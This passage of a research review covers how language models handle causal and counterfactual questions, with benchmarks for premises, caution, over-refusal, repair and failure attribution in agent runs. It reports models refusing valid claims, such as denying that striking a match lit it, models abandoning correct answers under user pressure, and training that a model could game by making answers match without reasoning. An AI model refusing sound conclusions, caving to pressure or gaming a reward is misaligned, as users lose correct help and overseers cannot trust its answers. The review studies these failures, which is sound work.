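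The shortcut works if Paris moves to Italy and the question is about the Eiffel Tower, but fails on the same question if New York moves to Canada instead. The networks never did well on irrelevant premises like the New York one, although a third of the fine-tuning examples had such premises. They reached 100% when fine-tuned on a new answer format without false premises, so fine-tuning was not harmful in itself. Mixing the false premises into the original training also worked much better, with accuracy approaching 100% on every type of question.

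The commercial models thus relied too much on stored facts, while the small networks relied too much on the premise. According to *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025), larger models often default to stored knowledge when a text contradicts it, though this varies with how coherent and reliable the text seems. That is often sensible, since an agent shouldn't conclude from a single web page that Paris is in Italy. But if an agent reads in a company's manual that restarting the company's database deletes the backups, it should trust the manual, even though databases don't usually work that way.

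### When the true answer is surprising

In a well-known study, Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who picked up their children late, and lateness increased because the fine had replaced a moral obligation with a price. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) took 40 findings from published policy research, some obvious and some surprising like this one, and asked four models what would have happened without the policy. Each model answered each question ten times with each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials.

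Some questions had three possible answers: increase, decrease or no significant change. When the models answered directly, they got 70% of the surprising cases right. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 14 points on these cases and by 27 points on the obvious ones. The published averages imply that the models had also started at between 69% and 74% on the obvious cases, so both kinds of case had about the same room to improve. Yanjie He argues that the models start reasoning from the intuitive answer and only partly overcome it.

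Some wrong answers may also come from misreading the question. Without the fines, lateness would have been lower, so the correct answer is "decrease". A model that expects fines to work will answer "increase", but so will a model that knows the study but misses the "not" in the question and gives the effect of the fines instead of their absence. Such misreadings would explain why models answering directly got more than a quarter of even the obvious cases wrong, and why writing out the steps helped so much with those.

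"No significant change" is also defensible on one reading, because lateness would presumably have stayed as it was if the centres had never introduced fines. With a prompt that described the models as experienced econometricians, accuracy on these questions fell from 72% to 53%, and 65% of the errors were "no significant change".

The paper also goes too far in calling intuitiveness the dominant factor in accuracy. Across all prompts, the models got 69% of the surprising three-answer questions right and 68% of the obvious ones. The paper bases its claim on an estimate that differences between individual cases account for about two thirds of the remaining variation. But the statistical analysis had already allowed for intuitiveness, so those differences must come from something else.

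Accuracy varied widely between models. On the surprising three-answer questions, GPT-5.2 scored 94.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 73.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 64.8% and GPT-4.1 43.2%, so not all recent models struggle with surprising results. Three human annotators, with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine, answered between 63% and 65% of the full set of 40 questions correctly, compared with 96.3% for GPT-5.2. Majority voting over ten answers raised accuracy on the surprising questions only from 69% to 72%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake.

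These questions are also closer to interventions than to counterfactuals in Pearl's strict sense. They concern a policy's average effect, with the sign reversed, rather than what would have happened to one parent on one afternoon.

### Grading an alternative history

WhatIfBench takes its 220 questions from sources such as Quora, the *xkcd What If* site and an alternative history forum. Of the questions, 113 are scientific or technical, 79 are historical or social, and 28 are a mixture. Wang and colleagues use GPT-5.4 to grade the answers in two ways.

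For the process score, GPT-5.4 turns an answer into a causal graph by splitting it into separate claims and drawing arrows between the claims that the answer connects. Arrows for contrast, background or mere sequence don't count. GPT-5.4 then decides whether the text explicitly supports each causal arrow.

process score = accepted causal links / all causal links

For the rubric score, each question has its own list of criteria, and GPT-5.4 gives each criterion a mark from 1 to 10.

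rubric score = sum of marks / (10 × number of criteria)

The final score is the average of the two, as a percentage. GPT-5.5 came first, with 65.9 for process and 63.3 for the rubric. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.4 for process but only 54.8 for the rubric.

Wang and colleagues then looked for faults in the answers that scored below 60. For every model, the most common fault was a causal gap, meaning an unsupported link or a missing step between two events. It occurred in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 61% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Only 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers drifted from the premise, compared with 30% of Claude Opus 4.7's.

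A supported link can still be false, however. For example, a model could answer that women in American combat aircraft would have ended the Second World War in 1943 because German pilots would have refused to fire on them. This claim is absurd, but the causal link should pass because it is explicit in the answer. The rubric penalises serious factual errors only if GPT-5.4 detects them.

The process score also depends on how strict the judge is. The judge, GPT-5.4, had instructions that included "Default to no", and it accepted between 54% and 66% of the causal links, depending on the model. Human auditors considered about 90% of the extracted links valid. People's process scores differed from GPT-5.4's by about 10 points on average, so the low scores probably reflect a demanding definition of support more than mistakes by the judge.

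An answer can lose marks under the rubric for omitting things the question did not ask for. One question was what would have happened if American women had flown combat missions in the Second World War. A model replied that the military effect would have been modest and the social effect much larger. It received marks of 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5, for a rubric score of 50%. It got the 3 because it did not explain how the armed forces could have come to accept women as combat pilots. Writers of alternative history call this the point of divergence, but the change was a given in the question, as it would be with do(). The model also lost marks for not mentioning Soviet women pilots, though its only instruction was to answer "carefully and directly".

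Wang and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.4, as a judge, favours GPT-5.5, a model from the same company. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged instead, the ranking stayed the same, GPT-5.5's score rose slightly to 65.1 and Claude Opus 4.7's fell slightly to 58.9. This is good evidence against favouritism, though the two judges could still share blind spots. Long answers had no advantage over short ones, and merely restating the question earned 6 points.

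No human experts answered the questions, so there is no human score to compare with 64.6. A historian writing a one-page answer might score 60 or 90. It is also unclear how much of the score reflects counterfactual reasoning. The six models rank in the same order as on a general index of model ability, except for one adjacent pair. WhatIfBench may largely reward knowledge and thoroughness, which would help with almost any essay question.

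### Changing the question and changing it back

Most counterfactual questions have no answer key, so a check that works without one would be valuable. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a check, called double counterfactual consistency. Suppose a company runs 4 servers for 10 hours at $2 per server per hour, and the question is the total cost.

1. The model answers the original question: $80.
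2. It changes something, say to 6 servers, and answers the new question: $120.
3. It undoes the change, which brings the number back to 4, and answers again.
4. The last answer passes if it matches the first.

The model does all of this in one response, after seeing a few worked examples. A model that loses track of the change will often fail the check. In the failed responses that Lin and colleagues discuss, the model had not undone the change correctly.

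Passing proves less than it seems to. A model that answers $60 both times also passes, which Lin and colleagues regard as a strength because it separates consistency from accuracy. The last answer also doesn't have to depend on the middle one being correct, although they write that it does. A model could answer $500 in the second step and still get $80 from the restored question, or even copy its first answer, which is still in view. They describe a stricter version that runs the steps separately and carries over only the previous answer, but they recommend it only where shortcuts are a particular concern, because it takes more resources.

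The check can also filter answers. The model retries until its first and last answers agree, which took 3.97 attempts on average. Lin and colleagues tested this on six fairly small models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. Filtering substantially improved most of the models' accuracy on school mathematics problems with an extra condition or an irrelevant detail.

The Qwen models were an exception on problems with irrelevant details, apparently because the worked examples disrupted their usual reasoning. Given instructions without examples, they were more accurate than normal. On altered programming problems, the filter helped the Llama models and hurt the others. It made little or no difference on the original mathematics problems.

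Some of the filter's gain may come from the extra attempts, because the baselines in these experiments had only one attempt per question. Majority voting over four ordinary answers would have been a fairer comparison. It would also have used less compute than the filter, since each attempt with the filter contains three answers.

On the altered mathematics problems, using the check as a training reward gave slightly larger gains than the filter did. But the reward depends only on whether two answers match, so a model can learn to make them match without doing the reasoning. Lin and colleagues had to stop training early to prevent this.

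### Does training help?

A more reliable reward requires correct answers, which are scarce because nobody can observe what would have happened. Researchers can get them from a simulated world by running it again with one thing changed. Astorga and colleagues had GPT-5 write such worlds as Python programs, adding one variable at a time. After each addition, an automatic check confirmed that the program still ran and that no variable was indirectly its own cause.

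They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on programs with nonsense variable names. They fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions to the questions, starting with two variables and moving up to four, six and eight. The table shows average accuracy on intervention and counterfactual questions about new programs.

| Model | Nonsense programs | Medical programs |
|---|---|---|
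| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B without this training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 without this training | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The trained model came close to GPT-5.5 on nonsense programs. About half of the improvement carried over to medical programs, which it was not trained on, but it still did worse on them than Qwen3-4B, a newer and slightly larger model. Llama 3.2 3B showed a similar pattern, with scores rising from 10.6% to 40.6% on nonsense programs and from 9.5% to 26.5% on medical ones.

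With the same number of training questions, gradually increasing the size of the programs worked better than using only the smallest or only the largest. For medical systems described in plain English, training on code even worked better than training on plain-English descriptions of nonsense systems. Training on code first and then on those descriptions worked best.

Large systems remained difficult. In a separate experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B on programs it had written raised its accuracy on counterfactuals with five variables from 19.5% to 29.5%, but with ten variables only from 3.0% to 8.2%. Training on programs written by GPT-5 gave similar results. The correct answers came from running the programs, so the model was learning from external feedback, although Astorga and colleagues describe training on its own programs as self-improvement.

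Fine-tuned models can learn a test's wording instead of its logic, as RoBERTa did on Corr2Cause, so the tests on unfamiliar material matter most. The medical programs are a fairly weak test of this kind because GPT-5 wrote them in the same format as the training programs. The trained Qwen2.5-3B model also improved on mathematics problems and three networks of probabilities from other sources, but Astorga and colleagues first converted those into programs too.

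*Executable Counterfactuals* changes the structure of the problems more. It trains models on code with if-else rules, and its tests include math word problems and code with while-loops, which repeat a step until a condition changes. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, is promising when a program can generate the problems in bulk. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) covers a wider range of causal questions with CauGym, a training set of seven tasks suited to five training methods. With suitable training, a 14-billion-parameter model outperformed a larger one across nine test sets. It also performed well despite noise and on questions unlike those in training.

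In CauSim, the model receives a complete description of the system and learns to work through it. An agent with a Python tool could often run the program instead and get the exact answer without any training. But an agent trying to work out what would have happened if it had not deleted a file usually has no such program.

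## Do models withhold causal advice when evidence is weak?

Most of the tests so far give the model enough information to answer the question. People who want advice often lack the evidence to settle theirs, and the model should then say so and explain what is missing. Recognising that the evidence supports no causal conclusion is a different ability from drawing the correct one.

Suppose the server company had never recorded its traffic. Its logs would show that each extra unit of servers goes with 3.5 extra units of cost, but not that 1.5 of those come from busy hours. If the company asked its agent how much it would save by running one unit fewer, the agent should say that it can't tell from the logs, and suggest running one unit fewer in randomly chosen hours to find out. That reply would be a mistake if the company had already run this experiment and its costs had fallen by 2.

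A model can err by endorsing a causal claim that the evidence doesn't support or by rejecting one that it does. If a test includes only claims with weak evidence, a model that rejects every claim will get a perfect score.

### Academic scrutiny and business advice

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) uses six scenarios about companies that adopted generative AI. Each involves a correlation that has other possible explanations. In one, companies that invested more in AI also cut more staff, but that pattern may only reflect their size or industry.

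Each scenario has two prompts. The academic prompt asks the model to examine the data "from the perspective of causal relationships". The practical prompt asks for help with a decision, a plan or a presentation to management. Four models answered every prompt ten times, giving 480 answers. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four, graded them from 0 to 3. An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required a specific alternative explanation such as a confounder or reverse causation.

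Okumura then collected new answers to the practical prompts and followed each with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The table shows the share of cautious answers. The recovery rate is the share of incautious first answers that became cautious.

| Model | Academic prompt | Practical prompt | After the request to reconsider | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
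| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% | 71.4% |

Okumura suggests that the models can express caution but that their tendency to be helpful suppresses it. The models' answers to the academic prompts do show that they can name the relevant confounders, but the two kinds of prompt differ in other ways besides their purpose.

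In five of the six scenarios, the practical prompt leaves out the data. One academic prompt describes a department that held fewer meetings after it adopted AI agents, and the question is whether the agents were responsible. The practical version mentions only that the company would like to adopt such agents too, followed by the question "Where should we start?" Every trial ran in a new session, so in the practical trials the finding was not available to the model and there was no correlation to be cautious about. Okumura left out the data to vary only the framing, but this also changed the information the model received.

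Only one practical prompt includes its data, a 40% fall in the time consultants took to write reports. It asks how the company should judge whether to adopt AI. The models gave cautious answers to this prompt 34 times out of 40, compared with once in 200 for the other five. The two Claude models and GPT-5.5 were cautious every time, and Gemini 4 times out of 10. Three of the four models therefore showed no suppression in the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison. Okumura attributes the difference to the open question, "How should we judge this?", but the data may matter just as much, and a single scenario can't separate their effects.

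The answers to the other five prompts could still be better, because the models almost never raised doubts about the evidence until the second message. A good consultant planning a company-wide adoption of AI, for example, might point out that nobody has shown it will raise productivity, and propose a pilot with a comparison group.

That second message repeats the key phrase of the academic prompt, so it identifies the fault to look for. Okumura did not test a neutral request to think again. Answers also earn credit for mentioning a confounder, whether or not the model changes its recommendation. And because every scenario calls for caution, the experiment can't show whether the same request would make a model doubt good evidence. To test this, someone could add scenarios in which a firm gave AI tools to a random half of its consultants, and count how often the request turns a justified "yes"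 into a hedge.

### Refusing valid claims

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests for both kinds of mistake. It has 5,147 short cases, some with a valid causal design, such as a randomised trial or a lottery, and some with a trap. In one trap, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. A refusal such as "More research is needed" earns no credit. A good refusal has to identify the problem and ask for the missing information, such as whether the balls were assigned at random.

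On a balanced set of 100 cases, most models rejected every invalid claim but differed widely on the valid ones.

| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40% | 96% |

Claude Haiku 3.5 refused to agree that striking a match caused it to light, because oxygen and the absence of wind were "also necessary". Newer and larger models are evidently needlessly cautious too, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer valid claims than GPT-3.5. The same problem affects counterfactuals. In one story, Bob pressed a button and a machine beeped. When asked whether the machine would have stayed silent if he hadn't pressed the button, GPT-5.2 said that this depended on possible timers and other triggers, none of which were in the story.

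Some of the benchmark's labels seem too cautious. In one case, the claim is that the German government caused the hyperinflation of the early 1920s by creating money to cover its deficits. All six models agreed and accurately explained how it happened, but the answer key rejects the claim because the story doesn't compare this policy with others. By that standard, the claim in the match example should be rejected too, since nobody compared the struck match with an unstruck one.

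### Rung collapse

People often picture Pearl's three levels as the rungs of a ladder. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) use the term "rung collapse" for answering a question on one rung with reasoning from a lower one. The server agent did this when it predicted the cost of holding X at 0 as 1.5, the average from the logs, instead of the correct value, 3.

The test for rung collapse used 1,360 cases from CausalT5k in which a correlation makes a false causal claim tempting. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the claim in 17.3% of cases, GPT-4 Turbo in 12.5%, GPT-5.2 in 3.7% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in about 1%. The correct answer is always "no", so these are error rates on invalid claims, and a model that refused everything would show no rung collapse. The test also doesn't detect flawed reasoning that leads to a correct answer, as when the server agent gets the right cost for X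 = 1 by confusing seeing with doing.

Chang and Geng also tested what happens when someone questions the answer. A plain "Are you sure?" led GPT-4 Turbo to correct 53.5% of its errors. A causal critique, written by another model without knowing the right answer, did about as well, at 55.9%. The model also gave up 3 of 49 correct answers after the plain question, but none after the critique. A neutral prompt might therefore have produced much of the recovery that Okumura found, though these rates depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-5.2 corrected 93.8% of its errors after "Are you sure?" in this experiment but only 24.5% in another. Every correct answer was "no", so giving one up meant abandoning a justified refusal, and this experiment doesn't measure needless caution either.

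Pressure from a user can have a much larger effect. On 304 questions about interventions in CausalT5k, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned three quarters of its correct answers under pressure, and its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%. This makes Okumura's recovery rates harder to interpret. A model that becomes cautious after a request to reconsider may be expressing uncertainty that its first answer left out, or it may just be going along with what the user seems to want.

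### Finding the problem in the data

The cases in CausalT5k describe the evidence in words, and the wording often reveals the trap. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave ten models raw data instead. Their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 75 simulated datasets with problems such as confounding and selection bias, and five versions of each kind of question. The easiest version names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it. The hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome.

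OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 40.7% of the available points when it answered directly and 43.0% when it could write and run code. Its direct score fell from 60.7% on the easiest questions to 17.8% on the hardest. With code, it fell from 56.7% to 32.8%. The grading may explain part of the decline, because the easy versions state much of what the graders look for. But in real life, the person asking seldom knows which confounder to mention. Code raised GPT-4.1's average from 25.2% to 37.3%. It lowered the average of Mistral-7B, a small model whose programs often failed, from 14.4% to 7.7%.

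In a separate test, Du and colleagues labelled a drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar" and gave the models data in which it was either good or bad for health. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash always judged the drink by its name, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet always called it beneficial. All three were right in two of the four combinations, the average expected from random guessing.

Sometimes the data don't support any causal explanation. Du and colleagues asked models whether Dutch research funding figures revealed a bias against women. Every model they tested either answered yes or invoked Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within subgroups reverses in the totals, as in the drug example. A proper analysis supports neither answer, because the differences within disciplines are small enough to be due to chance.

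All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem persists in much newer ones. *CausalDS* tests models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and some of its questions cannot be answered from the available data. Models that correctly answered nearly every answerable question still abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. GPT-6 Astra was the best at telling the two kinds apart. When models tried the same question ten times, their estimates stayed fairly stable, but they switched between answering and abstaining.

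### Netflix's human, actor and critic

Okumura proposes giving the causal check to a separate agent from the one that makes the recommendation. Netflix has a working system along these lines. Chou, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, describe oci-agent, an open-source tool that the company released in June 2026 and uses for more than 100 analyses a month. It divides the work into three roles:

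- The principal, a human, writes the analysis plan, which specifies the treatment, the outcome and the possible confounders. This person also reviews the results and is accountable for them.
- The actor, a language model, runs the analysis in a prepared notebook that uses standard statistical software.
- The critic, also a language model, interprets the results, looks for gaps and judges whether the estimate is reliable.

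The notebook runs a fixed set of checks, so the critic doesn't have to rely on its own sense of caution. One tests whether the treated and untreated groups had similar characteristics before treatment. Another uses the propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. When this score is close to 0 or 1, the data contain few comparable people in the other group. The workflow then drops everyone with a score outside 0.1 to 0.9, and the critic must warn that the result applies only to those who remain.

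Netflix used the tool to study whether a new type of entertainment keeps members subscribed. Given only the plan, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a reasonable regression and wrote a polished report. With the full workflow, the same model produced an estimate a quarter as large, and the critic flagged that most members had a very low probability of trying the new offering. Chou and colleagues attribute the gap to early adopters, who may be keener on Netflix to begin with. That explanation is plausible, but nobody knows the true effect, and the smaller estimate also covers a narrower group of members.

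Public data with known answers provide a better test. On 231 simulated datasets, the critic approved 192 estimates and rejected 39, and the approved ones were significantly more accurate. Chou and colleagues also used a job-training experiment that raised average earnings by $1,794. They replaced its control group with two comparison groups from general surveys, whose members differed greatly from the trainees, and disguised the data so that the model couldn't repeat the published figure. With the harder group, the tool's median error was 52%, and the critic withheld approval in 19 of 20 runs. With the easier group, the median error was 19%. The paper doesn't report how often the critic approved those estimates or how many accurate estimates it rejected in the simulations, so its rate of needless refusal is unknown.

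The checks also cover only recorded characteristics. If the server company's logs leave out traffic, hours with many servers and hours with few could look alike in every other respect. The critic could then approve an estimate of 3.5 per unit of servers when the true effect is 2. The person who writes the plan has to spot the missing variable.

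## Can an agent find the step that caused its failure?

An agent whose run has failed usually has only its log to work from, unlike the critic in Netflix's workflow, which gets a fixed set of checks to run on an analysis. The log may contain dozens of steps, most of them harmless. The agent can read the log and judge which step went wrong, or it can test a suspect step by counterfactual replay, changing that step and rerunning the steps after it to see whether the outcome changes.

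### Replay needs a placebo

Suppose a developer replaces step 12 of a failed run, lets the agent continue from there many times, and sees it succeed in 55% of these reruns. Step 12 may still have had little to do with the failure, because the agent might often succeed on a second try anyway. The developer also has to rerun from step 12 with the original action left in place. If 40% of those reruns succeed, replacing the step raised the success rate by only 15 percentage points.

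An effect of that size is hard to measure. With 20 reruns of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 16 points, as large as the effect. Reducing the error to 5 points takes nearly 200 reruns of each kind.

Replaying a failed run without changes succeeds far more often on some tasks than on others. *MASIF* (2026) compares repairs with unchanged replays, using teams of agents in seven configurations. On one set of mathematics problems, unchanged replays succeeded for 42.1% of failed runs, and repairs had no clear benefit beyond that. In four other configurations, repairs succeeded for substantially more failed runs than unchanged replays did.

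Retrying a failed web task rarely helps. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures of three multi-agent systems running DeepSeek V4 Flash. Starting over up to three times rescued at most 6.9% of them, even when the system reflected on its failed answer or a critic reviewed it. A single change at a suspicious step rescued 20.2%. Fresh runs repeated the original failure only 68% of the time, even at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Most of the other fresh runs must have failed in a new way, since so few succeeded.

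Rerunning the agent from the start is an imperfect control for a change at one step, because it also resamples everything before that step. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restore the exact state before the step and continue with either the new action or the original one, which they call a placebo. They write that none of the earlier replay methods they reviewed reports such a control.

The agents handle refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. A second model reads a failed run and proposes a replacement action for one step. The run is then continued five times with the replacement and five times with the placebo, and the model's score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo. Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, with 51.3 points over 62 failures. GPT-6 Astra came 8th and Claude Fable 5.1, run below its top reasoning setting,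 came 12th, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. There were five failures that no model could repair.

Current models can therefore often find a change that works, at least in favourable conditions. The models were diagnosing runs already known to have failed, and the runs came from small, weak agents rather than from the models themselves. Canale and Soulis also kept only failures that the placebo rarely fixed, so the score is little guide to performance on failures that often disappear on a second try. A repair can also work without undoing the original mistake. If an agent overlooked the refund policy at step 10, opening it at step 40 might still save the run.

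Finding the repair after a failure is also different from preventing the failure. In a second test, a supervisor watched the run and could replace one irreversible action before it happened, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest of five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs.

### When repairing one step changes nothing

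Replay can also miss a step that caused the failure. When two errors are each enough to cause failure, the but-for test identifies neither as a cause. Suppose an agent reads an outdated refund policy at step 12 and confuses two customers with the same name at step 17. If either error alone would make the refund wrong, correcting only one of them won't fix it.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 account of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event, handles this by letting the test change other parts of the run as well. Roughly, step 12 is a cause if there is some setting of the other steps under which its error leads to failure and its repair leads to success. If step 17 is repaired, the outcome depends on step 12, and vice versa, so both errors are causes. Further conditions limit which settings are allowed, since otherwise almost any step could be made to look like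 a cause. Halpern's later version treats the two errors together as the cause and each as a part of it.

The account also covers backup causes. Suppose the agent deletes a folder at step 12, and a clean-up script at step 20 would have deleted it anyway. The folder is lost with or without the agent's mistake, so the but-for test does not identify the mistake as a cause. Halpern and Pearl allow us to hold fixed what the script actually did, which was to delete nothing because the folder was already gone. With that fixed, the folder would have survived if the agent had left it alone at step 12, so the agent's action was the cause.

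Testing combinations of steps takes many trials. A 60-step run has 60 single steps to test but 1,770 pairs. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) looks for a run's minimal repair family, which is every set of changes that rescues the run and contains no unnecessary change. For the refund, the family has one member, the pair of changes to steps 12 and 17.

Actual causation doesn't say how to divide credit between the two repairs. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this by making the repairs in every possible order and averaging what each one adds when its turn comes. With m candidate repairs, and v(S) as the success rate after making the repairs in set S, the credit for repair i is

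φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summing over all sets S that leave out i

Shapley values always add up to the total gain. In the refund example, whichever repair comes first adds nothing and the second adds full success, so each gets a credit of one half. If either repair alone had been enough, the first would add full success and the second nothing, and each would again get one half. The Shapley values therefore don't distinguish the two cases. The repair families do, and a developer needs that information to know whether she must make both changes or can choose one.

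### Finding the step by reading the log

Replaying a run requires restoring its environment, which is impossible if the agent has already emailed a customer. Most research therefore tests whether a model can find the faulty step by reading. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the earliest "decisive error" in each run, meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The definition assumes that later steps are then corrected too, so correcting step 12 also corrects step 17, which avoids the problem of two sufficient errors. The experts read the logs without replaying the runs, and were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels.

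GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, and the right step in 14.2% when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. Each figure comes from the method that worked best for that measure. Random guessing, averaged the same way, finds the right step 11.6% of the time. Telling GPT-4o the correct answer to the task raised its step-by-step score from 15.3% to 25.5% on automatically generated systems, but didn't help on the hand-built one.

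Scores on newer benchmarks are much higher, though not always for good reasons. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each was made by injecting an error into a successful run and was kept only if the run then failed, so the cause is known from an experiment and not just from an expert's judgement. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated".

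Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that the injected errors are easy to spot. In the two agent systems that record the agent's reasoning, a simple word classifier found the error in 95–100% of runs, even though it saw only one step at a time and could not compare that step with the rest of the run. In ALFAgent, one of the two, the recorded reasoning stops right after the injected error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning is correct 99.7% of the time.

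Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found 56–59% of the ALFAgent errors. Models fine-tuned on the benchmark found almost all of them, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. The models without fine-tuning lost at most 9 points, so they had not relied much on the absence of later reasoning to locate the error, and their lower scores probably reflect real ability better.

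Another benchmark, AFTraj, includes both injected errors and failures that agents produced on their own. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty turn in 54.5% of the natural failures, while a word classifier found it in 20.0%. On the injected errors, the classifier beat GPT-4.1 by 65.7% to 48.1%. There were only 55 natural failures. They came mostly from different kinds of tasks than the injected errors, so task type may explain part of the reversal.

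A method can also guess the faulty step from its position. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always picking the final step scores between 67% and 96% on earlier benchmarks. On their own benchmark, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. To account for such guesses, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports attribution scores as the gain over a guess based on position.

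Exact matching has the opposite problem when a run has more than one defensible diagnosis. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16% were marked by all three experts, and 56% were marked by just one. In one example, one expert expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

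In and colleagues scored models on how well they ranked the steps, giving the most credit for placing the steps with the most expert votes at the top. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1 on a hand-built system and 0.79 on automatically generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that results on Who&When were poor because it accepted only one answer, not because the models were weak. That is plausible, but they also used newer models, combined three answers from each and changed the measure. Some of the experts' disagreements may also be mistakes, and a model gets credit under this scoring for repeating them.

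These benchmarks may still overstate the models' ability. Zhao and colleagues point out that the runs come mainly from simple tasks rather than from work such as software changes that span many files.

### CausalFlow and the correct answer

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) combines replay with automatic repair. For each step of a failed run, a language model writes three small corrections. The system replaces the original step with each correction in turn, then either reruns the later steps or has a model predict the outcome. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if at least one correction turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise. The system keeps the successful correction that changes the fewest words.

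The comparison methods are Self-Refine, where the model criticises and revises its answer, and Self-Reflection, where it diagnoses its error and answers again. The table shows the share of failed runs each method repaired.

| Benchmark | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% |
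| SealQA Hard (web questions) | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| MedBrowseComp (medical browsing) | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. On three of the benchmarks, its repairs were more local than those of the other methods, which helps developers see what went wrong. But a high repair rate can reflect low initial accuracy. On GSM8K, the agent had to record its work in a structured format, which reduced its initial accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 88.1% for an ordinary single attempt. Repair raised it to the same 88.1%, below Self-Reflection's 90.2%. The MBPP results are also hard to check, because the paper reports 523 passes and 488 failures, a total of 1,011, on 947 problems.

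The comparison includes no plain retries or placebo, which matters because the score takes the best of three attempts. If later steps run afresh and succeed by luck 5% of the time, a harmless step has a 14% chance of scoring 1. With ten harmless steps, the chance that at least one scores 1 is 79%. Such luck doesn't affect MBPP, where running the tests settles the outcome. On the other three benchmarks, a model predicts the outcome, so its errors can have the same effect. A manual check of 30 repairs from each of the two browsing benchmarks confirmed 90.9% on SealQA Hard and 86.2% on MedBrowseComp.

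CausalFlow also depends on the correct answer, which the repair prompt includes with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer made almost no difference on GSM8K and raised the result on MBPP by 6.4 points, but lowered it by 6 points on MedBrowseComp and 21 on SealQA Hard. Since the full repair rate on SealQA Hard was only 21.9%, nearly all the repairs there may have depended on seeing the answer. On both browsing benchmarks, the comparison methods worked only from the material the agent had collected, so the largest advantage in the table, on MedBrowseComp, does not come from a fair comparison.

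Validating a repair requires another source of truth, because the repair is scored by whether a verifier accepts the new outcome. A programming agent can often use tests for this. An agent answering a medical question for a real user usually has no verifier, and if it already had the correct answer, it would not need the repair. In *InT* (2026), a model proposes one-step corrections to its own failed reasoning for use in training, and these also work better when the model sees a reference solution.

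### The same comparison in training

Correct answers are less of an obstacle in training, where developers often have them or can measure success in some other way. The problem is again to separate the effect of an action from luck. REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning, makes an action more likely if the run's total reward, or return, was above a baseline, and less likely if it was below. For an action a in state x, the update is proportional to

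(G − b) × ∇ log π(a | x)

where G is the return, b is the baseline, and π(a | x) is the probability that the agent chooses a. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change the agent's parameters to make a more likely.

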